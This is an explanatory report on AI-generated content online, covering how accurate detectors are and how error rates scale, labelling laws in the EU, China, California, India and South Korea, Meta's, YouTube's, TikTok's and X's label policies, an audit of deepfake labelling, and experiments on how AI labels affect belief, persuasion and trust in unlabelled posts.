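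Simple changes to the audio sharply lowered that score. Shifting the pitch by up to two semitones cut the detection rate for two of the most common families of decoder from over 99% to between 1% and 3%. The classifier still recognised more than 99% of the real tracks after every kind of alteration. A classifier trained on only one family detected almost no tracks from the others. The classifier seems to detect traces of a decoder and label a track as human if it finds none. An AI song that has been altered or made with an unfamiliar decoder will therefore usually pass as human, while a human song will rarely be mistaken for AI.

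Further training on altered tracks or a new decoder restored the accuracy, and Afchar and colleagues compare this retraining to updating antivirus software. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that still recognises the patterns after someone speeds up or slows down the track.

### What small error rates add up to

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the detector the company runs on its own catalogue misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer receives about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day. If it also receives 90,000 human ones, it misses about 180 AI tracks a day (about 66,000 a year) and wrongly flags fewer than nine human ones (up to 3,300 a year). At most about one in 10,000 flagged tracks would then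 be a mistake.

These are the company's own figures, and they apply best to generators the company already knows, such as Suno and Udio. At this scale, a less accurate detector would wrongly flag far more human tracks. *IncrementDET* (2026) describes a system that can learn to detect new music generators as they appear. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human tracks, it caught 90.8% of the tracks from the twelve generators it had learned. At Deezer's volumes, that setting would wrongly flag 900 human tracks a day.

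The harm also depends on how common AI-generated content is. Take an invented detector that is wrong 6% of the time in both directions, and run it on a million posts:

| | 40% of posts are AI-generated | 2% of posts are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated posts | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| AI-generated posts flagged | 376,000 | 18,800 |
| AI-generated posts missed | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Human posts wrongly flagged | 36,000 | 58,800 |
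| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 76% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second it checks 980,000 human posts and wrongly flags 6% of them, three times as many posts as the AI-generated ones it catches. For only one in ten flags to be wrong while it catches as much AI, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.2%. An AI share of 40% is close to Pangram's figure for long LinkedIn posts, and 2% is close to its figure for Reddit replies. The same software could therefore be tolerable for long LinkedIn posts but useless for Reddit replies.

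A detector gives each post a score, and the platform chooses how high the score must be before it flags the post. With a higher threshold, the platform usually flags fewer human posts by mistake but misses more AI-generated ones. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago Booth School of Business suggest that an organisation first decide the highest rate of false accusations it will accept, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors by how much AI text they miss at that rate.

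LinkedIn said that in early tests its system correctly flagged generic posts 94% of the time, but The Next Web notes that it gave no data on false positives. A catch rate means little without a false positive rate, because a system that flagged every post would catch all the generic ones. If 40% of a million posts were generic, a 1% false positive rate would mean 6,000 wrong flags and a 10% rate would mean 60,000.

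LinkedIn's figure also concerns the quality of posts, not whether AI wrote them. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes how editors sorted thousands of posts into generic and original, usually with several people reading each one, and how machine learning models then learned the difference. Someone who writes platitudes by hand could lose reach under this system, and by LinkedIn's own standard that would not be a mistake.

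### Why text is harder than music

A three-minute song at CD quality contains almost eight million sound measurements in each channel, and a decoder can leave traces in all of them. A LinkedIn post may have only 100 words, and a person could have chosen any of them. Text also loses its metadata when someone copies it from a chatbot into a posting box. A text detector therefore has to rely on style, such as how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies between sentences.

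Commercial text detectors do well on longer passages when nobody tries to fool them. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three of them in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words that well-known authors had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI models wrote from a short prompt. When Epoch showed the models five passages by an author and asked for something in the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the AI-written passages. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more.

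Zero false positives in 495 passages is a good result, but the test is too small to confirm Pangram's claim of one in 10,000. A detector that wrongly flagged one passage in 200 would have about an 8% chance of producing no false positives in a test that size. The passages were also long and written by professionals, so the results may not carry over to short posts by people writing in a second language.

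Other detectors do much worse. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that some tools in a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, recognised all of the human writing, while others got every text wrong. The Guild argues that writers who have spent decades learning to be clear and economical have a style that overlaps with what AI has learned to produce. If so, the same people will be falsely flagged repeatedly. Someone who posts every day and has a 1% chance of a false flag each time can expect three or four a year, and a writer whose style resembles a chatbot's can expect many more.

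### Work that is partly AI

Deezer's error rates describe songs that are wholly human or wholly AI-generated. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2026) tests songs that mix the two. The researchers took 150 songs with separate recordings of the voice and the backing, and passed one or both through a decoder to imitate AI generation. Their detector classified every song correctly when both parts were real or both were decoded. But it classified 99% of the songs with a real voice over decoded backing as fully AI-generated. With a decoded voice over real backing, the share was 55%, which fell to 12% when they turned the voice down and rose to 89% when they turned it up.

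The detector relies mainly on high frequencies, where drums and other backing instruments usually dominate. Its result for a partly generated song therefore depends partly on how loud the generated part is. The researchers built a second system that estimates which part is generated. It works better, but it still has the most trouble distinguishing a real singer over generated backing from a fully generated song.

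Even with better software, platforms would have to decide which mixtures of human and AI work count as made with AI. Suppose one musician sings over AI-generated drums and another puts an AI clone of a famous singer's voice over a real band. A measure of how much of each song is AI might give them similar scores, but listeners would probably care much more about the second. Afchar and colleagues also warn against reading a detector's score as a "percentage of AI content", since it reflects the software's confidence. For text, Pangram and GPTZero can return a verdict of "Mixed", but they analyze only the final wording, so they can't show whether a person supplied every idea in a post that a chatbot then rewrote.

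### Asking users and reviewers

User reports cover posts that the software misses. More than a million people clicked LinkedIn's slop button in its first two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*). But a click records an opinion, and people may also click because they dislike the author or the argument. Substack, a newsletter service, has instead let readers scan posts and comments with Pangram's detection software since July 2026. The scans are better evidence than a guess, but they are subject to Pangram's errors.

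Listeners can rarely tell AI music from human music. In an Ipsos survey commissioned by Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people could not tell two AI songs from a real one. Images and video are easier, though experts still disagree. In the Rijsbosch study, three researchers with substantial experience of AI-generated content classified the same 50 social media posts as fully generated, partly generated, not generated or unclear, and agreed 74% of the time. Different pairs of them classified the remaining posts and agreed 83% of the time. They examined five posts at length without finding clear signs of AI, but all five had an AI label from the platform.

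Reviewers can identify AI posts more accurately if they look at the account as well as the post. LinkedIn's system for catching AI comments checks the wording and also how fast and how often someone comments. Forty thoughtful replies in ten minutes are suspicious even if each one reads as if a person wrote it.

### What an appeal can repair

YouTube lets most creators remove an automatic label they disagree with by selecting "No" in the AI disclosure question. This corrects false positives at once and takes little work for YouTube, but it also lets creators remove correct labels from AI-generated videos. YouTube therefore makes the label permanent where it has stronger evidence, such as when a creator used YouTube's own AI tools or a reviewer has checked the video. According to its announcement, labels are also permanent on files whose C2PA metadata shows that they are fully AI-generated,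 but its help page extends this to any content with C2PA metadata. Read literally, the help page's rule would prevent a creator from removing a mistaken label from a real video if its metadata recorded only a small edit.

Human review of every appeal takes a lot of staff time if the detector makes many mistakes. In the 2% example above, the detector would wrongly flag 58,800 people for every million posts. If one in ten appealed and each case took ten minutes, reviewers would need 980 hours. They would also need evidence that the detector did not have. A musician can send the separate recordings behind a song, and an illustrator can send sketches or a layered file. The writer of an 80-word post usually has nothing to show, and running the same detector again will probably give the same answer.

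Appeals also do little to make up for lost time, since a post that returns to people's feeds a week later will have missed most of the attention it would have received on its first day. Appeals correct only false positives, because creators have no reason to complain that their own AI-generated videos lack a label. *IncrementDET* recommends that platforms calibrate a detector on their own catalogue and look for further evidence before they act against a musician, so that fewer people need to appeal.

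## Which content must be labelled, and how much of it is

EU law and the largest Western platforms require visible labels mainly on AI-generated material that could pass for real, whereas China's rules cover much more. Even the narrower rules are often not followed. When researchers searched four platforms for sensitive topics in August 2026, only a third of the deepfakes they found carried a label.

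### Who has to act under EU law

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for companies that make AI tools and for those who use them. A provider, such as OpenAI, must mark its generator's output with a signal that software can read. A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, must tell the audience when it publishes a deepfake.

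PPC Land points out that the duty to show a visible notice is narrower than the duty to mark files. A generated picture of a dragon needs a signal in the file but no notice on the screen. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People must get the notice by the time they first see the content. The rules are lighter for satire and other creative works, so that the notice doesn't spoil them.

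Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but a late amendment gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The EU published the amendment on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Deployers got no extension. Some of the tools in the September upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues may therefore not yet have been legally required to mark their files.

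The AI Act's disclosure duty for deployers leaves out two groups that matter a great deal on social media. The first is people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who posts a fake flood video for fun has no duty to disclose it, but an advertising agency that posts the same video does. The second is platforms that only host other people's uploads. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) strongly encourage these platforms to preserve the markings in files, but the AI Act does not make them liable if they don't.

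The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers part of this gap. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, public health and fundamental rights, among other things. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on deepfakes as one way to do so, along with an easy-to-use tool for users to flag such content. Labelling is not strictly required, because platforms can choose other measures, but the Commission's 2024 guidance on elections recommends labelling deepfakes and keeping the label when people reshare them. Platforms must also enforce their own terms, so a labelling rule that Instagram writes for itself has some legal weight in the EU.

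### Four tests for a deepfake

The Commission published its guidelines on 20 July 2026. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities are likely to follow them. The guidelines split the definition of a deepfake into four tests, and content must meet all four to count as one.

The content must show a person, object, place, event or "entity", a term that covers animals and other living things. This subject must be real or plausibly able to exist. The content must closely resemble the real thing, which is likely if it is photorealistic. It must also falsely appear authentic or truthful in the setting where people will probably encounter it, whatever its creator intended.

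An AI-generated video of a flood in a real city meets all four tests. A dragon over the same city fails the second, even if it looks realistic. A cartoon of the mayor wading through the water fails the third. Special effects in a feature film usually fail the last, because audiences expect them.

The second test is broader than its wording suggests. Legal scholars had disagreed over whether "existing" meant an identifiable person or event, a reading that would have excluded an invented woman in an invented café. The guidelines include her because someone like her could exist. Under the guidelines, publishers should also consider everyone who may see the content, including people with weak digital skills, so an image that most users would recognise as AI-generated can still be a deepfake.

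The AI Act covers deepfakes made with AI, while Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act covers any generated or manipulated media, including Photoshop composites and video-game footage passed off as real footage of war.

### China, California, India and South Korea

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, whether or not the content is realistic. Companies that run generators must embed metadata in the files and add a visible or audible notice to many kinds of output. Anyone who posts such material, including private individuals, must declare it. Platforms must then check the file and label the post according to the evidence: as AI-generated if the metadata shows it, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform itself has found traces.

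California puts most of the burden on AI companies. Its AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to let users add a visible one. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and requires large platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users from January 2027. Creators have no general duty to label what they post.

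India and South Korea come closer to Europe's focus on content that looks real. India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to require labels on synthetic audio and visual material that looks real. Large platforms must ask uploaders to declare whether their content is synthetic and use technical means to check the declaration. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it and to give clear notice where people could mistake the output for reality. The government said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

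Someone who posts a video worldwide may have to label it in China and India, but in the EU only if they used AI professionally. California does not require any particular person to label it. These differences give global platforms a reason to write a single rule of their own.

### What each platform asks for

Rijsbosch and colleagues compared the written rules and label designs of four platforms in August 2026.

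| Platform | What creators must disclose | Where viewers see the label |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio, but not images (until December 2026) | On the post for some content, only in the description for the rest |
| TikTok | Generated or heavily edited content with realistic scenes or people | On the post |
| X | Nothing, though creators can add a label | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | On the video or directly below it; in the description for unrealistic or slightly altered content |

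The wording of labels also varies. Instagram's main label reads "AI info", while X uses "Made with AI" and adds a separate "Made with Grok Imagine" label for content from its own generator. TikTok uses "Creator labeled as AI-generated" when the creator discloses AI use and "Contains AI-generated media" when TikTok applies the label itself. YouTube sometimes names the source of its information, such as OpenAI. X's label doesn't link to an explanation, so viewers can't learn who added it or why.

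Limiting disclosure to realistic content spares millions of people from having to label harmless cartoons that viewers already know aren't real. Realism is also easier to judge than truth, because a reviewer can usually assess it from the post alone.

YouTube used to take the topic into account as well. Google's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* describes the earlier system, in which most labels appeared only in the expanded description, but videos about health, news, elections or finance also got a more prominent label on the video itself. In May 2026 YouTube replaced this with a single format for all photorealistic content. The new format is simpler and makes more labels visible, but it no longer singles out the topics where a false impression could do the most damage.

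### Meta's labels since 2024

Meta's current labelling system grew out of a case about a video made without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to make the gesture look inappropriate. Meta left it up, and the case went to the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board agreed that the clip broke no rule, because the relevant rule covered only AI alterations. The Board recommended that Meta label misleading altered media instead of removing it.

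In May 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" labels to content when it detected industry-standard signals in the file or the user disclosed AI use. Photographers soon complained, because editing software such as Photoshop can leave an AI signal after a small retouch, and real photographs were getting the same label as wholly generated ones. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* presents the company's own account of the problem. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info". According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), this did not change which images got the label, so a photograph with a speck of dust removed by AI was still labelled the same way as a wholly generated scene.

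Meta later began treating AI-created and AI-modified posts differently. According to its help page, Meta puts an "AI info" label on posts whose signals show that AI created them. If the signals show only that AI modified a post, viewers have to open a menu to find out. This protects photographers, but it can also hide serious manipulation, because a real street photograph with one generated missile also counts as modified.

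Few people seem likely to open that menu. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than 380 billion views of "AI info" labels on Facebook and about 26 million taps or other actions on them, roughly one action for every 15,000 views. On Instagram the ratio was about one in 17,000. The figures suggest that very few viewers see information that requires a tap, but they don't show that people ignored the label, since many may have needed nothing more.

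In a case about a video from the 2025 Israel–Iran war, the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) called on Meta to adopt separate rules for AI-generated content, strengthen its detection tools and provide details about the origin of media at scale. Čejková (2026) also criticised the company in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*. Drawing on a case of AI-fabricated health disinformation on Facebook in Czechia, she argued that Meta had moved from removing such material to labelling it and leaving users to judge.

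On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its labelling rule for AI-generated content on Instagram and Facebook from realistic video and audio to realistic images. Meta limits the reach of posts that break the rule. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), creators must label content that viewers could reasonably mistake for a real image, video or recording. Stylised work and minimal edits remain exempt. Meta may also warn creators before they publish if its systems detect signs of AI, which gives those who forgot the label a chance to add it.

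*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) described this as tougher enforcement of an existing duty to label anything AI-generated. But the duty was new for still images, which Meta's help page had expressly exempted. Until December, someone could post an AI-generated photograph of an explosion on Instagram without breaking any disclosure rule, although Meta might have labelled it. Meta said it made the change because users want to know whether realistic content is AI-generated. It announced the change on the day the EU's grace period for marking AI-generated content ended.

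### Labels on accounts

A platform can label a single image or video, or it can label an account to describe whoever appears to be behind it. Account labels matter most for AI personas, which are accounts whose public face is an AI-generated person. In May 2026 Instagram began testing an optional "AI creator" label. Hypebeast's *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels* reports that the label appears on profiles, Reels and ordinary posts.

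That name could mean either a human artist who works with AI or a person who doesn't exist. On 31 August Instagram changed it to "AI generated profile" and added a description noting that the account's images may feature AI-generated characters. *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people dislike following a profile that seems human and later learning that the person is generated. Instagram also said it would limit the reach of AI personas that don't use the label. Facebook followed in December with an "AI-generated Page" label, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

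Labels on posts and labels on accounts give different information, so neither can replace the other. If an AI persona shares a genuine photograph of Lisbon, the photograph needs no label, but followers may still want to know that the woman recommending a restaurant there is AI-generated and has never eaten at it. If a real travel blogger posts one generated sunset among 500 photographs, an account label would mislead people about the photographs, and only a label on the sunset would help.

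### Everything, or only what could deceive?

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which people generally valued AI labels and would have preferred them on all AI-generated content, not just realistic content. China's approach comes closest to this. A universal rule is simpler because a creator only needs to know whether AI made the post, not whether a stranger would believe it. Even specialists find the second question hard. When pairs of the researchers used a long codebook to judge whether posts were deepfakes, they disagreed on about one in six.

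Realism also has little to do with whether AI content crowds out human work. The anime pictures that took bookmarks from Pixiv's illustrators would need no label under the rules of Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, since nobody would mistake them for photographs. The same goes for the animated dramas about cruel fruit that Harrison Dupré mentions as exempt from Meta's new rule. Labels that appear only on convincing fakes don't help someone who wants to see less AI slop, and a feed filter based on those labels would let the cartoons through.

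A universal labelling rule has to specify which edits made with ordinary software require a label, as Meta found in 2024. If a single AI retouch counts, a large share of photographs would need a label, and the label would no longer distinguish a retouched wedding portrait from a fabricated image of a war. Platforms would also need to identify AI use in drawings and short texts, where detection is weaker.

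Platforms could collect more information about AI use than they display. YouTube already does something similar, with a prominent notice for realistic content and a line in the description for animation. If creators had to declare all substantial AI use, a platform could warn viewers only about posts that might fool them and use the other declarations for filters, separate rankings or payment rules. Viewers would see fewer warnings, and those who want less AI-generated content could still avoid it. How well this worked would depend on how accurately creators declared their AI use.

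### How it was made, or what harm it could do?

Researchers also distinguish labels that describe how someone made a post from labels that warn about its possible effects. "Made with AI" is a process label, and "This video may mislead you" would be a harm label. The choice matters because a label for AI use would have missed the looped Biden clip, whose editor needed no AI, but would apply to a teacher's AI-generated diagram of the heart that misleads nobody.

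Harm labels aim at what people worry about, though they are much harder to apply. Software can read a watermark in a fraction of a second, but deciding whether a video misleads requires someone to understand its claim, know the facts and consider how the audience will take it. Politicians and their supporters will dispute many of those decisions, and the platform will look as if it is ruling on political truth. Process labels avoid most of these disputes because whether a file came from a generator is a factual question, even if the platform can't always answer it.

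The EU's deepfake definition combines how the content was made with whether people could wrongly take it for real. This is a rough proxy for harm, and it errs in both directions. A harmless generated photograph of a beach can meet all four tests, while a cartoon that spreads a lie about a candidate fails them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found many potentially harmful posts of the second kind, such as clearly stylised depictions of politicians. Platforms therefore need their rules on fraud, impersonation and election lies whether or not they label AI well. YouTube used to add a stronger notice to content about elections or health, which was a simple compromise because software can recognise a topic far more easily than a falsehood.

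### How many deepfakes carry a label

The best measurement so far is the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. At the end of August 2026, they used new accounts to search each platform for 20 keywords and collected 150 posts for each. Fifteen concerned subjects where deception could harm the public, such as "war", "migrants", "police" and "climate". The other five, including "deepfake" and "madewithai", were meant to find openly AI-related posts. After removing duplicates, posts with several images or videos, and anything older than late August 2023, they had 10,722 posts.

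The researchers then drew 500 posts at random, 125 from each platform, of which 100 came from the sensitive keywords and 25 from the AI keywords. For each post, they first judged whether the visuals were generated or manipulated, answering yes only if they saw clear signs. Then they applied the Commission's four tests from the standpoint of a viewer with weak digital skills who watches once at normal speed.

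The audit classified 177 of the 500 posts as generated or manipulated, and 75 of those as deepfakes. The 400 posts found with sensitive keywords included 43 deepfakes, or 11%. Fourteen of those 43 had a label, which is the audit's main figure of 33%. The study's abstract describes these labels as "platform-applied", but the count appears to include labels that creators added with the platform's own tool. If so, the companies themselves found fewer than 14 of the 43.

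The figure is imprecise because it is based on only 43 posts. If they were a random sample of such deepfakes, the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, so even at the top of the range more than half would have no label. The rates for single platforms are based on about 11 posts each. One extra label would change a platform's rate by about nine percentage points, so ranking the four would be unwise.

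How the researchers classified posts also affects the result. They required clear signs of AI generation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, which may be the least likely to carry labels. Conversely, they judged posts as an inexperienced viewer would, so they included some that most people would see through and that a platform might reasonably have considered too obvious to label. On X, an unlabelled deepfake breaks no disclosure rule.

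The 59 deepfakes in the sample that had view data got a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, because a few went extremely viral. These figures include deepfakes from the AI keywords and don't describe the unlabelled ones separately. The researchers collected posts that the platforms were recommending, so a typical deepfake probably gets far fewer views. Two to four weeks later, the platforms or the uploaders had deleted only four of the deepfakes.

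Labels were much more common where creators were open about AI. Counting every kind of post in the full collection, the researchers found these shares:

| Platform | Labelled posts, sensitive keywords | Labelled posts, AI keywords | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |

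These percentages measure how often labels appear, but not how often platforms miss AI-generated content, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts needed a label. Instagram may have labelled the most because it detects more AI-generated content, because its users post more of it, or because its recommender system showed the researchers more of it. Its lead is also smaller when only on-screen labels are counted, because two in five of its labels were in the description.

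Some creators disclose AI use through a watermark or a caption over the video. The researchers found such a mark on 31 of the 141 posts that they judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered, but in 14 cases it was only a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which many viewers wouldn't recognise. In total, 58% of the 141 posts had either a mark like this or a standard label. Earlier audits found labels on about half of AI-generated posts at best, though they defined and sampled the content differently. TikTok had added most of the labels in the 2026 sample. In August 2025, by contrast, AI Forensics found that creators had labelled 30% of posts from automated AI accounts on TikTok, and TikTok itself only 1%.

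### What platforms report to the EU

Platforms could answer many of these questions from their own records. The Digital Services Act requires them to explain their moderation decisions to affected users and submit those explanations to a public EU database. But nobody can search the database for labelling decisions by these four platforms. It has a tag for "synthetic media", which only Instagram and X appear to use, and only Instagram's entries allow a useful breakdown.

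Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's entries in the database had that tag, and in 99.97% of those cases Instagram had removed the content or reduced its reach. The database records removals and reduced reach but not labels, so these figures don't show how often Instagram only labels content. Meta reported more than 330 million labelled pieces of content on Instagram in October 2024 alone. The 9.31% is a share of Instagram's moderation decisions, so it doesn't measure how much synthetic media the platform hosts.

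Meta's count has the opposite gap. It covers labelled content that people saw, but not the total number of AI-generated posts, how many went unlabelled or how many labels creators successfully challenged. A platform could report all three by checking a random sample of its posts by hand each quarter, and the results would be far more informative than the database or the count of labels.

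## How labels change what audiences believe and do

Researchers have tested AI labels mostly in online experiments that show one group a labelled post and another group the same post without the label. Labels fairly consistently lower belief in a post and usually reduce liking and sharing. They do much less to stop the post from persuading people, and they can make people trust unlabelled posts more.

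### Belief in the labelled post

Most of these experiments use paid survey sites to recruit volunteers, who tend to be younger and better with technology than the general public. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, avoided this problem by using a panel that draws its members at random from British postal addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 panel members read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of earnings. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT, next to a small "AI" icon.

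Readers who saw the label rated the article's accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Their interest in learning more about the policy was also lower, by about 3% of that measure's range. The label had no detectable effect on their support for basic income or on their general concern about online misinformation.

A random half of the participants first read a short text explaining that generative AI can write like a person and that news outlets had started to use it. This made them more lenient toward the labelled article, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to make them harsher. Their estimates imply that the label lowered accuracy ratings by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and by about 0.08 among those who had. Unfamiliarity may therefore cause part of the penalty, and if so, the penalty should shrink as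 people get used to AI text.

The effect seems to be larger for fake photographs. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found that labels lowered belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. When asked whether the pictured event had really happened, these groups rated the labelled images about 0.09 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 (roughly 0.27 standard deviations) than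 the group that saw no labels did.

### Does the label help people find the truth?

Lower belief is an improvement only if the claim is false. Wittenberg's images were all misleading, so that study couldn't show what a label does to a true claim. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested both true and false claims. Its 1,354 participants, half from the United States and half from the EU, each saw 24 news-like posts with a caption and a picture. People made half of the pictures and AI made the rest, and half of the claims paired with each kind were true. After each post, participants answered yes or no to whether they believed its main claim.

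One group saw no labels, and another saw a correct label on every AI image. In a third group a third of the labelling was wrong, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one. Compared with the group that saw no labels, the two labelled groups performed as follows:

| Type of post | How often people judged the claim correctly |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | More often |
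| True claim, AI-generated image | Less often |
| False claim, human-made image | Less often |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear difference |

When people saw a label, they leaned towards judging the claim false, which made them more accurate on false claims but less accurate on true ones. If labels had made them think harder, their judgement of both should have improved. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people used the label as a shortcut. This is understandable, because few people spend more than a few seconds on a post, but a label about a picture's origin doesn't show whether the caption is accurate.

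The benefit was also small. People correctly rejected the false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it wasn't. Most already doubted these claims, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers also scored how well people separated true claims from false ones, regardless of how trusting they were in general. Someone who can't tell true from false scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At these scores, a typical person would accept about 41% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them. The difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so labels probably did little overall harm in this test, but there is no sign that they helped people judge the news better.

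Participants were sceptical of the labels they relied on. In the group with faulty labels, 72% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images. So did 67% of the group whose labels were all correct, even though they had seen none. Most participants expected even occasional mistakes to make people lose trust in a labelling system. Yet the group with faulty labels used them to decide what to believe, and about three-quarters of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

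### Persuasion

A reader can doubt a post and still be persuaded by it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion directly by asking 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy before and after showing them an AI-written message about it. The study used four less-discussed policies, including salaries for college athletes and imports of medical drugs. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest got no information about the author.

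On average, the messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. This shift differed by only 0.11 points between people who saw the AI label and people who saw no label. The margin of error was just under two points either way, so the experiment can rule out the label reducing the messages' effect by much more than a fifth, but it could miss a smaller reduction. Participants had noticed the label, since 95% of those who saw it believed that AI was the author. The label also did not significantly change their ratings of the message's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

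Only older participants reacted to the labels. AI-labelled messages moved them about three points less than the same messages labelled as human. But a platform would not normally label everything else as human, so the comparison with unlabelled messages is more useful.

Labels lowered accuracy ratings in the British experiment but not in the American one, perhaps because the labels were so different. "Expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" sounds more like a recommendation than a plain statement that ChatGPT wrote the text. The American participants also came from Prolific, a survey site whose users know AI text relatively well, and the British label lowered ratings least among people who had just read about AI text. Neither experiment found that labels affected support for the policy, but the British evidence is weaker because everyone read an article about basic income, so there is no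 way to tell how much the article itself persuaded people. If it changed few minds without a label, the label had little effect to reduce.

Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages by hand and chose subjects on which few people hold firm views, which made the messages more likely to stay persuasive when labeled. An accurate argument for importing drugs is no weaker because a machine wrote it, so a reader who is persuaded by it after seeing the label may be acting sensibly. But a fabricated video persuades only by seeming to record something that happened. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had been warned about them, which is harder to defend as a reasonable response.

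Some studies do find that health messages are less persuasive when people are told or believe that they come from AI. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also covers an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, and did so more when participants thought they were talking to a human.

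### Posts without a label

If some posts have an AI label, viewers may reasonably conclude that the rest are genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from research on fact-checking, in which Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without a warning.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment mainly to test whether labelling some images makes people believe unlabelled ones more. People who had seen labels rated the unlabelled images 0.019 higher on the scale from 0 to 1 than people who had seen none, an increase about a fifth as large as the drop for labelled images. The increase was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for AI images without labels. Only the first was statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show that the two differed.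 If the increase really was larger for real photographs, much of the effect in this experiment was welcome, because people became more willing to believe genuine news pictures.

The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, but it found no increase in belief in true claims with such pictures. Examples outside the study would include an old photograph reposted as today's news, or one cropped to hide what was happening. AI labels can't flag either, because neither involves AI.

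The two experiments may disagree partly because they tested different things. Every real photograph in the German study showed a real event, so the study had no false claims paired with genuine pictures and could not have detected this problem. Its question was also about the event in the image, whereas Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked about the claim in the caption. A viewer who sees no label may decide, often correctly, that the photograph is real and then accept whatever the caption says about it.

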